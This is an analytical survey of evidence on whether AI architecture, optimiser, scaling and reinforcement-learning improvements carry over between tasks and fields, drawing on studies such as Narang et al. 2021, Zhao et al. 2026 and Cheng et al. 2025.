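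DeepMind's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* attributes the gain in accuracy to new designs and training procedures based on the evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints on proteins. In one of those procedures, the network learned to fill in hidden entries in the table of related sequences, much as BERT fills in missing words. Only about 170,000 protein structures were known, a small number by the standards of language models, so the network also trained on its own predictions for proteins whose structure nobody had measured. AlphaFold 2, often counted as a success for the Transformer, is good evidence that attention is useful for proteins, but weak evidence that a general design works there without help from biology.

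In control, which covers games and robots, the Decision Transformer (2021) treated a game like text, as a sequence that repeats three items: the reward still wanted, what the player sees, and the move the player makes. A GPT-style network learns to predict the next move from recordings of earlier play, using about 500,000 steps for each Atari game. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing games, captioning images, holding conversations and controlling a robot arm.

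For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind reused a trained model as well as the method. It took a model already trained on images and text from the web, wrote the movements of a robot arm as tokens, and continued training the model on robot demonstrations. Google reported a 62% success rate in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for the previous system. RT-2 was also a far larger model, so web training may not account for the whole gain. It could apply the movements in its demonstrations to new objects and instructions, but it learned no new movements from the web.

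Diffusion image generators start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time. They usually used a convolutional network for this until William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a Transformer in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). Their Transformer processes a sequence of patches from a compressed version of the image. They had to add inputs for how much noise remained and what kind of object to draw. They trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet images and found that more computation reliably gave better pictures. OpenAI's video generator Sora (2024) used the same approach, with patches that extend over time as well as space.

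### How much of the gain came from the architecture

The Transformer also uses an idea from vision, the residual connection. Each attention and feed-forward step has one, which adds the step's input x to its output f(x) and passes x + f(x) to the next step. Each step therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Residual connections became standard through the ResNet, which researchers developed in 2015 to classify photographs. They are now in the networks for text, speech, proteins and robots described above.

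By 2021, researchers were often comparing new Transformers with ResNets trained in the old way. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the 2015 ResNet-50 design and changed only its training. They used a newer optimiser, trained for up to 600 passes through the data instead of 90, and varied the images more heavily, such as by blending two into one. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.3% to 80.4%. Their 300-pass version reached 79.8%, the same accuracy that Liu and colleagues list for a Vision Transformer that needs a similar amount of computation. Anyone who had compared that Transformer with the published ResNet result would have credited the architecture with a gain that came from training.

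Giving both networks the same training does not make the comparison fair either. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best training procedure for one design may not be the best for another. In their experiments, the 600-pass procedure was best for ResNet-50, but one Vision Transformer did better with the 300-pass version. They also repeated one training run with 100 different random starting points, and the results had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a lead of one or two tenths of a point may be due to chance.

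Liu and colleagues separated the effects of training and design more carefully. They started with a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, without adding attention. Modern training alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the network's layout, for example by cutting the image into patches at the start, widening the network, using larger filters and removing most of the activation functions between layers. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin Transformer that uses the same amount of computation. Training therefore closed about half of the original 5.2-point gap between ResNet-50 and Swin, and design changes other than attention closed the rest. Researchers had already tried each of these design changes in convolutional networks over the previous decade, but never all together.

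It was still possible that Transformers would pull ahead with web-scale data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* by pretraining NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
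| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The best NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so data and computation had added 3.5 points, while the choice between convolution and attention had made almost no difference. This contradicts the two-to-fourfold advantage that Dosovitskiy's team had found for Vision Transformers, probably because that team compared them with ResNets. Smith and colleagues complain that many studies of Vision Transformers use such weak baselines. They conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network, meaning one that is flexible enough and trains stably.

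The comparison is imperfect. The Transformer results come from other papers and a slightly different version of the image collection, and the NFNets were tuned for the newer Google chips used for the estimates. All four networks also score about 90% on the single benchmark used, which leaves little room for differences. Still, for image classification, most of the gain that people attributed to the Transformer seems to have come from data, training and computation. Combining convolution and attention may work better than using either alone. *CoAtNet* (2021), which uses both, reached 90.88%.

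The same may not be true of other fields. In speech, the Conformer experiments showed clear differences between designs of the same size trained on the same data, though with only 970 hours of recordings. In translation, the Transformer beat its rivals while using less computation, so extra computation cannot explain its lead.

### Hybrids and other recent changes

Developers have kept changing the Transformer, and the more successful changes replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. A mixture of experts, for example, keeps the attention and the residual connections but replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with many, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token.

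Other developers have replaced most of the attention layers. Attention requires a lot of computation on long inputs, because doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention and state-space layers avoid this by keeping a running summary, as a recurrent network does, but in a form that can be trained in parallel. A fixed-size summary loses detail, so developers usually keep some ordinary attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, have one ordinary attention layer for every three linear attention layers. Moonshot reported that its hybrid did better than full attention after the same training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combines state-space layers, a few attention layers and a mixture of experts.

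By contrast, MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid design for its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers said that hybrids had looked just as good on the usual benchmarks, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only in larger models. A design improvement can therefore fail to carry over even from a smaller model to a larger one of the same kind.

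LLaDA (2025), a diffusion language model from researchers in China, starts with a blank answer and fills in tokens over several rounds, in any order. It still uses a Transformer, but each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Google showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

All of these designs are modifications of the Transformer, though the name fits less well when only a quarter of a model's layers use attention. Their details come mainly from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their best systems, so outsiders might not know if one of them had replaced attention entirely.

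### What adoption proves

Many researchers took the spread of the Transformer as a sign that one design would serve all of AI. In 2022 Neil Houlsby, who worked on the Vision Transformer, told Quanta Magazine that Transformers or their derivatives would quite likely replace convolutional networks. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas said they were popular because they had "the potential to become universal". But he noted that many of the newer vision models still included the best parts of convolution, and he expected future models to use both Transformers and convolution.

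A method can also spread for reasons other than quality. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. The Transformer's history shows signs of this. Vaswani and colleagues compared two kinds of attention that in theory need similar amounts of computation, and chose the one that could use highly optimised code for multiplying matrices. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a ResNet with attention along rows and columns in place of its 3-by-3 convolutions. It was reasonably accurate for the amount of computation, but it ran too slowly on Google's chips for them to test it extensively at large scale, and even a good design is unlikely to become popular without such tests.

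Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, develop this into a broader criticism of unification. They argue that machine learning is highly path-dependent. Researchers have spent years building software for neural networks and learning how to make them work, so anyone who tries something else starts with worse tools, less experience and less chance of recognition. They cite metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are, and where a decade of published improvements mostly disappeared once other researchers accounted for the growth in computation. They also cite ConvNeXt as evidence that part of the Transformer's success in vision came from engineering that other networks could use.

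The history of computer vision supports this only in part. In 2020, convolutional networks had better tools, more prestige and researchers experienced in using them, but Transformers displaced them within a few years. The difficulty of switching therefore did not keep the field from changing. However, the results with NFNets suggest that accuracy gave researchers little reason to switch. Smith and colleagues mention another possible reason: a Transformer lets developers use similar components for images, text and other data. If so, some fields adopted the Transformer because others already had, and each new adoption is weaker evidence of how good it is.

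Fishman and Hancox-Li also worry about what happens after everyone has switched to Transformers. Developers with a model that is supposed to work everywhere may be tempted to do without experts in the field, who know which data to use and how to recognize a wrong answer. AlphaFold 2 and Whisper suggest that this would be a mistake, since both relied on such knowledge. Researchers also lose a way to check their results. They can trust an answer more when several different methods agree on it, even if they are unsure of each method, but ten Transformers that agree might all be making the same error. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that this argument requires alternatives that work reasonably well, but add that such alternatives will not appear unless someone invests in them.

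They also raise a question that matters for skill transfer, which is whether a model that handles many tasks uses the same internal mechanisms for all of them or is many separate models sharing one network. In 2022 nobody knew where the leading models fell between these extremes. The Transformer's adoption across fields doesn't help answer this, because both kinds of model would be Transformers.

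Shared tools let a fix made in one place reach everyone quickly. This is the best reply to the critics, and Fishman and Hancox-Li agree that it is a real benefit. They compare the Transformer to the common objects and languages that let scientists from different disciplines work together without agreeing on everything. One fix of this kind is FlashAttention, a 2022 program from Stanford that computes ordinary attention with far fewer transfers to and from the chip's memory, so it runs faster and gives the same result. Any field that uses ordinary attention can benefit without redesigning its models.

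FlashAttention carries over reliably because it doesn't change what the network computes. A new activation function or position encoding does, so it may help with text but do nothing for proteins. Still, a common architecture lets researchers easily try an improvement in another field, which probably speeds up progress even if many attempts fail.

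## Experiments on whether changes to architecture and optimiser carry over

Fields that adopted the Transformer usually changed their data and training as well, so controlled experiments better isolate the effect of a single change. Researchers train a baseline model and a version with one change, using the same data and about the same amount of computation, and compare the two on several tasks. They train both models from scratch, so these experiments test method reuse.

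A change to architecture or optimiser may help with translation but not with summarisation. It may also work only in its inventors' software, need different training settings, or stop helping in a larger model. Only the first kind of failure is direct evidence against the claim that improvements carry over from task to task, but the others are easy to mistake for it.

### More than forty changes in one codebase

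Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) started this line of research with *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer in about three years, but the most widely used models included few of them. Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of these changes to find out why.

Their baseline had 223 million weights, with 12 layers to read the input and 12 to write the output. They pretrained every version to restore missing passages in about 34 billion tokens of web text. They then measured the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. They fine-tuned each pretrained version on three tasks: the SuperGLUE tests of language understanding, summarising news articles, and answering factual questions from memory. Separately,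 they trained each version to translate English into German without pretraining.

All versions ran in the same codebase. With a few exceptions, they also used the same hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights).

Most of the changes did not help. The table gives the baseline and six of the changes. Higher is better in every column except the loss.

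| Version | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | Summaries | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.8 | 17.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
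| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 26.8 |

The second finding, which gets less attention but is more relevant here, is that most of the changes that did help were useful in all three settings (pretraining, fine-tuning and translation). Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. All 15 also beat it on SuperGLUE, 14 on question answering and 11 on translation, but only 7 on summarisation. Six beat the baseline on every measure. Three of these were activation functions that multiply two transformed copies of a vector together, including SwiGLU. The others were RMS normalisation (a simpler way of keeping the vectors to a standard size) and two mixture-of-experts designs.

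The uniform gains on SuperGLUE probably overstate how much the changes helped. A version with a different activation function, GeLU, had the same pretraining loss as the baseline but scored four points higher on SuperGLUE, so the baseline may have had an unlucky fine-tuning run. Narang and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs only for the loss early in pretraining, where it was small.

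The successful changes fell into three groups. Some were minor, such as a new activation function or normalisation. Others made the model larger or slower. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, has 1.1 billion weights, and the mixture of softmaxes, which combines several output distributions, trained more than a third slower than the baseline. The third group were first developed in the codebase used for the experiments. They included the mixture-of-experts designs and some versions of the Synthesizer, which adds learned attention patterns that do not come from comparing queries and keys.

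Some changes also failed to carry over between tasks. Transparent attention, which adds connections from every layer that reads the input, came from research on translation. It kept a tiny gain there, but its SuperGLUE score fell by 17 points and its summaries became much worse. One Synthesizer variant and Fixup, a method for setting the initial weights, also harmed fine-tuning while leaving translation almost unchanged. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, did well on SuperGLUE and question answering but badly on summaries.

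Narang and colleagues checked whether their own errors might explain so many failures. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by testing 25 configurations. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one lowered the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

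Narang et al. (2021) concluded that changes to the Transformer often do not carry over "across implementations and applications". Results for the Universal Transformer suggest that implementation was often the larger problem. Its inventors reported a gain of 0.9 BLEU over the ordinary Transformer on English-German translation, but on the same task in Narang et al.'s codebase, it scored 2.7 BLEU below the baseline. The failure must therefore have come from the code, the training settings or the strength of the baseline.

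### The same question with larger models

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (May 2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the 2021 study with newer changes and models of 1.2 and 3 billion weights. Their baseline followed Meta's Llama 2, so the newer changes had to improve on a design that already included SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two of the changes that had helped with everything in 2021. Both studies tested the activation function GeGLU. Its results were nearly identical to SwiGLU's in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues could not measure a difference between the two.

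Their main measure was average accuracy on 12 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. It scored 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They counted any change that moved the score by more than two standard deviations as a nominal gain or loss.

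Zhao and colleagues refer to 20 modifications, but this number includes the baseline, so they tested 19 changes.

| Result at 1.2 billion weights | Changes, with the difference from the baseline in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nominal gain (6) | Softpick +0.9, HybridNorm +0.7, QK-Norm +0.5, Sandwich Norm +0.5, ReLU² +0.5, Selective Attention +0.4 |
| Within noise (7) | QK-Norm with GeGLU +0.3, Gated Attention with QK-Norm +0.3, Softmax-Cap +0.2, Selective Attention with QK-Norm +0.2, Value-Residual +0.2, GeGLU +0.1, DenseFormer −0.2 |
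| Nominal loss (6) | Differential Transformer −0.5, LayerScale −0.9, HyperConnections −2.0, AttnRes −6.1, SSMax −6.2, Sigmoid Attention −16.1 |

If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by 19. After this correction, only the gains from Softpick and HybridNorm remain significant. Softpick lets attention give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. HybridNorm normalises vectors before the attention step but after the feed-forward step.

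This calculation may still overstate the evidence for HybridNorm, because it treats the standard deviation as known exactly, although it was estimated from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained QK-Norm and Softpick three times each, and pooling all nine runs gives a more reliable estimate of the noise. With that estimate, Softpick still passes the corrected threshold, but HybridNorm, which was trained only once, does not.

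They then trained 12 of the changes in models with 3 billion weights. Three of these runs diverged, which means the numbers in the network grew out of control and training collapsed. HybridNorm was among them, and it diverged with all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known instability in deep networks that normalise after the feed-forward step.

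The other nine changes had effects in the same direction as before. Seven beat the larger baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while Sigmoid Attention and AttnRes again did much worse. But the ranking changed considerably. QK-Norm with GeGLU, whose effect had been within noise at 1.2 billion weights, now had the largest gain, and Softpick fell from first to sixth.

Seven of the 12 changes produced gains, which does not fit well with the study's title. But Zhao and colleagues chose these seven because they had all scored above the baseline in the smaller model. They also trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are.

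### When a lower loss does not help with tasks

Sigmoid Attention replaces the usual attention weights, which must add up to one, with a separate weight between zero and one for each token. Its loss on held-out text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average task accuracy was 16 points lower. SSMax, which multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, had a loss 3.0% above the baseline's, and its accuracy was 6 points lower. AttnRes had about the same drop in accuracy as SSMax, but its loss was 13% above the baseline's, so comparing losses would have revealed the problem.

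Zhao and colleagues suggest that Sigmoid Attention spreads its weights too thinly to pick out a single word. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. LAMBADA is one of 12 tasks, so this accounts for only about 3.5 points of the 16-point average drop. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other tasks, which are too small to explain the rest, so their breakdown by task is less reliable than their average.

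Sequence length may also explain part of the mismatch. The formulas for Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both include sequence length, and many test questions are much shorter than the 1,024-token training sequences.

In the 2021 study, pretraining loss was a fairly good guide to results after fine-tuning. Its rank correlation with those results was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summaries and 0.69 for the factual questions. Transparent attention was a clear exception, with much worse results than the baseline although its loss was only 2% higher. An improvement in loss therefore usually helps with many tasks, but researchers still need to test performance on each task, especially after a change to attention.

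### Failures between codebases, recipes and sizes

Softpick's success is less straightforward than it seems. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) introduced the method in *Softpick* to stop attention from placing large weights on an irrelevant first token, which ordinary attention does partly because its weights must add up to one. Their formula for the weight on token i, given attention scores x, is

max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|

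Zhao and colleagues tested a different function under the same name. They computed the ordinary attention weights, subtracted 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and set any negative results to zero. For four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the original formula gives weights of about 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0. The version they tested gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0.

The original Softpick did not scale well. In a model with 340 million weights, it performed about as well as ordinary attention. In one with 1.8 billion, it was 2.5 to 6 points worse on all four question-answering and word-prediction tasks that Zuhri and colleagues tried, using the same hyperparameters as for ordinary attention. The strongest gain in the 2026 study came from a related function, so it is a new result and does not confirm Softpick.

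HyperConnections has a similar problem. The full method replaces the single residual connection with several parallel streams and mixes them before and after each step. Zhao and colleagues' codebase did not give access to the inputs of each step, so they tested a reduced version that has two streams and mixes them only at the output. It lost 2 points at 1.2 billion weights and diverged at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues say that the method's inventors reported gains in a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and that DeepSeek-V3 used the method.

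DeepSeek's own account does not support the second statement. The architecture section of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a compressed form of attention, a mixture of experts with a new way of balancing the load between them, and training to predict several tokens ahead. For other details, it refers readers to DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024, several months before the HyperConnections paper. DeepSeek-V3 also has 671 billion weights, so Zhao and colleagues may have confused the two when describing the inventors' experiments.

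AttnRes, from Moonshot AI, replaces the plain sum in a residual connection with a learned weighting of the outputs of earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues say their code matches one of the published versions line by line. They also say Moonshot reported gains on difficult science questions with a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Both results could be right if AttnRes needs a larger model, more experts or different hyperparameters, but we cannot tell which from the 2026 experiments.

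The evidence on carry-over between tasks is more favourable. Averaged over three runs, the modified Softpick beat the baseline on 11 of the 12 tasks, and QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them, did so on 9. Results for single tasks are noisy. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the unchanged baseline on different chips, its average moved by 0.01 points, but its score rose by 2.9 points on one set of yes/no questions and fell by 2.1 on a pronoun test. Still, most of the failures in both studies happened when researchers moved a change to new code, new settings or a new size. Once a change worked in one setup, it usually helped with most of the language tasks in that setup.

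This evidence is limited to tasks involving text, and the 12 tasks of 2026 are all in English. The training sequences were short, so changes designed for long documents had little chance to help. Zhao and colleagues report training each model on about 23 billion tokens, but multiplying their number of steps by their batch size gives 46 billion. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, 23 billion tokens is a normal amount in an experiment, but it is low for a model with 3 billion weights and far less than developers use for commercial models.

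Narang and colleagues also did not tune the hyperparameters for each change. They argue that a truly useful improvement should work without special settings. Keeping the hyperparameters fixed does test how easily a developer could adopt a change. But hyperparameters chosen for the baseline give it an advantage, so a change that failed might have worked with its own settings.

### Optimisers and the cost of a weak baseline

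Most language models use the optimiser AdamW, which keeps running averages for each weight and uses them to set that weight's step size. Newer optimisers such as Muon and Soap treat each matrix of weights as a whole. Inventors of new optimisers often claim that their methods train a model up to twice as fast as AdamW. An optimiser makes few assumptions about the subject matter, so a better one is a good candidate for helping on every task.

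In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about 500 million weights, they tuned each optimiser's hyperparameters one at a time until no further change gave a significant improvement. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest model. If an optimiser needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that AdamW reaches with 14 billion, its speedup is 1.4.

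Many of the claimed gains came from poorly tuned baselines. In a popular recipe based on GPT-3, raising AdamW's learning rate alone made training about twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights. A new optimiser that is twice as fast as this baseline may therefore be no better than AdamW with a proper learning rate. After tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

The remaining gains shrank as the models grew, with the best speedups falling from about 1.4 times at 130 million weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The largest models also showed no gain on downstream tasks. After training on 193 billion tokens, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for Muon. Extrapolating from their fitted curves, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights if both trained on 20 tokens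 per weight. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon for its much larger Kimi K2, but there is no published AdamW run at the same size to compare it with.

The amount of data also affects which optimiser is best. Muon was best when models trained on about 20 to 80 tokens per weight, but Soap and another optimiser, Kron, overtook it at 160. All three gave larger speedups with more data, which partly offsets the decline in speedup as models get larger. Commercial models can train on more than 1,000 tokens per weight, far more than in the main experiments.

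Another benchmark from 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, instead ranked two optimisers that average out noise in the updates above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in their most carefully tuned experiments, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so averaging helps more. Even for the same task, the best optimiser can therefore depend on batch size, and so on how many chips a laboratory has.

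As with image networks, the best settings for one method may not suit another. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights from growing too large, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimiser. The fairest way to compare two methods is to tune both equally, but this takes so much computation that researchers can rarely do it with large models.

### Gains that grow with computation

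The optimisers helped small models most, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, suggests that the Transformer helped large models most. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that better methods made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

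They measured each improvement by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs computation C to reach some loss and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. At the smallest scale they tested, all the changes together, including the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers, gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the changes' effects partly overlapped. Even with generous estimates for untested changes, such as better data, the total gain was below 100.

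They then trained models of several sizes to see whether f depends on C. The part of the loss that more computation can remove often follows a power law, aC^(−α). If the old and new methods have exponents α₁ and α₂, setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where k is a constant. With equal exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing as long as the power laws hold.

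For most changes since 2017, including newer activation functions and normalisation, the exponents were nearly equal. The Transformer's exponent was noticeably larger than the LSTM's, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that this advantage grows roughly as computation to the power 0.35, so ten times as much computation would slightly more than double it.

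They extrapolate to the computation used for leading models in 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. Better advice on how to divide computation between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. A developer with a small budget would have seen only a small part of this progress.

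They extrapolated a very long way, from models with at most 29 million weights to the scale of 2023, where a small error in an exponent has a large effect. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had found that changes in the exponents contributed little. Their evidence came from published results for many different models, which cover larger scales but do not isolate one change at a time.

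*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but offers another explanation. Developers were rapidly increasing their computation, so they may have looked for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed budget, they might have found more improvements for small models.

Small experiments can make a change look more or less useful than it is at larger scale. A laboratory that tests a new optimiser on a model of 130 million weights will probably overestimate its value. One that had compared Transformers and LSTMs only at very small scale would have underestimated the Transformer. So when a change seems to help in one field but not another, the only reason may be that one field uses larger models.

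### Scaling curves for different kinds of data

More computation is the improvement with the best evidence across different kinds of data. At OpenAI, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained separate Transformers on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems for *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They compared the results with earlier ones for text. In every case the loss followed the same type of curve,

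L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, C₀ is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. The last column of the table follows from α.

| Data | α | Fall in the removable loss with 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | 10% |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.17 | 32% |
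| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |

For text, the researchers could not estimate L∞, so the 10% refers to the whole loss. The curves have the same shape, but the same increase in computation reduces the loss by very different amounts, even for two versions of the same images. A fall in loss also does not translate directly into better performance on a task, so the table cannot show which field progresses fastest.

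The best network shape also differed. For text, the best width (the length of the network's vectors) was about 100 times the number of layers. For images, video and mathematics, it was about 10 times, so the best networks were much deeper and narrower. The Transformer carried over with few changes, but copying the best proportions for text would have produced a worse image model.

Henighan and colleagues also found that the best model size grew with computation at nearly the same rate for every kind of data, roughly as C^0.7. For text, however, later research from DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier estimate for text to small models, incomplete counting of weights and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Henighan and colleagues came from much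 the same team and used similar methods, so the similar rates they found across kinds of data may partly reflect a shared error.

The mathematics experiments also tested generalisation to problems harder than those in the training data. Larger models did better on these problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Among models that did equally well on the training problems, size made no further difference.

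All of these models used the same basic architecture, so the curves are evidence that scaling up a Transformer helps with each kind of data, but not that a new activation function or optimiser that helps with text would also help with images. There is some evidence that the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers carries over. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, who found that the Transformer's loss also fell faster than the LSTM's in models of speech sounds. The switch therefore seems to have had an advantage that grew with scale in two fields. Other researchers, including Bansal and colleagues in a 2022 study of translation, have found that architecture has little effect on the exponents, so an advantage that grows with scale may come from a few large changes and not from architectural improvements in general.

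## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning in one subject improves others

To test for skill transfer, researchers train a pretrained model with reinforcement learning in one subject and compare its scores in other subjects before and after. The experiments on architectures and optimisers cannot show whether learning one task helps with another, because they train every model from scratch.

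These experiments need models with public weights. Most use GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, starting from a base model, which does not yet follow instructions reliably. The choice of starting point strongly affects the results.

### Training on one subject and testing on six

The broadest comparison is in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems on mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include zebra puzzles, where a solver works out from clues who lives in which house. In the simulation problems, the model predicts what a short program will output without running it.

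Researchers drew 3,000 problems at random from each of six subjects and used each set to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They tested every copy on 13 tasks covering all six subjects. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the model had trained on a different subject. Scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly moved unless the model had trained on that subject. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

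The benefit of training on other subjects also depended on the difficulty of the test. Such training readily improved scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It helped much less on the harder AIME mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench programming problems. It had almost no effect on ARC-AGI, where a model must infer a rule from coloured grids.

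Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems per subject and found a similar asymmetry. Their logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and their puzzles cover 36 other types. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and last training steps.

| Training subject | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
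|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on problems about liars and truth-tellers raised the mathematics score by almost as much as training on mathematics. Most of the gain in the first column therefore depends little on what the training problems were about. Either the model could already do the mathematics and any training brought out that ability, or training taught it something more basic, such as giving its answer in a form the grading program can read.

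### Pretraining exposure and other explanations

Cheng, Hao and colleagues favour the idea that the model already had the knowledge. Pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the base model has skills in these subjects but uses them unreliably, and reinforcement learning on almost anything makes it use them more. Logic puzzles and simulated programs are rarer in the data, so the model has less existing skill to draw on and has to learn from direct practice. They cite work by others in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. The effect was much weaker in other model families, so the large gains in mathematics may partly be specific to Qwen.

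The hypothesis is plausible, but the design cannot prove it, because every copy of the model had the same pretraining. To test it, researchers would have to pretrain two models that differ only in how many logic puzzles are in their pretraining data, give both the same training in mathematics, and compare their logic scores. Yang and colleagues offer the same hypothesis for their results, but acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of pretraining coverage from the effects of overlapping knowledge or training dynamics.

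Difficulty could also explain these results, because the tasks that gained least from training on other subjects were also those where the model started lowest. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% makes a task much easier to train on but barely changes the accuracy score, so it would look like no transfer in these experiments.

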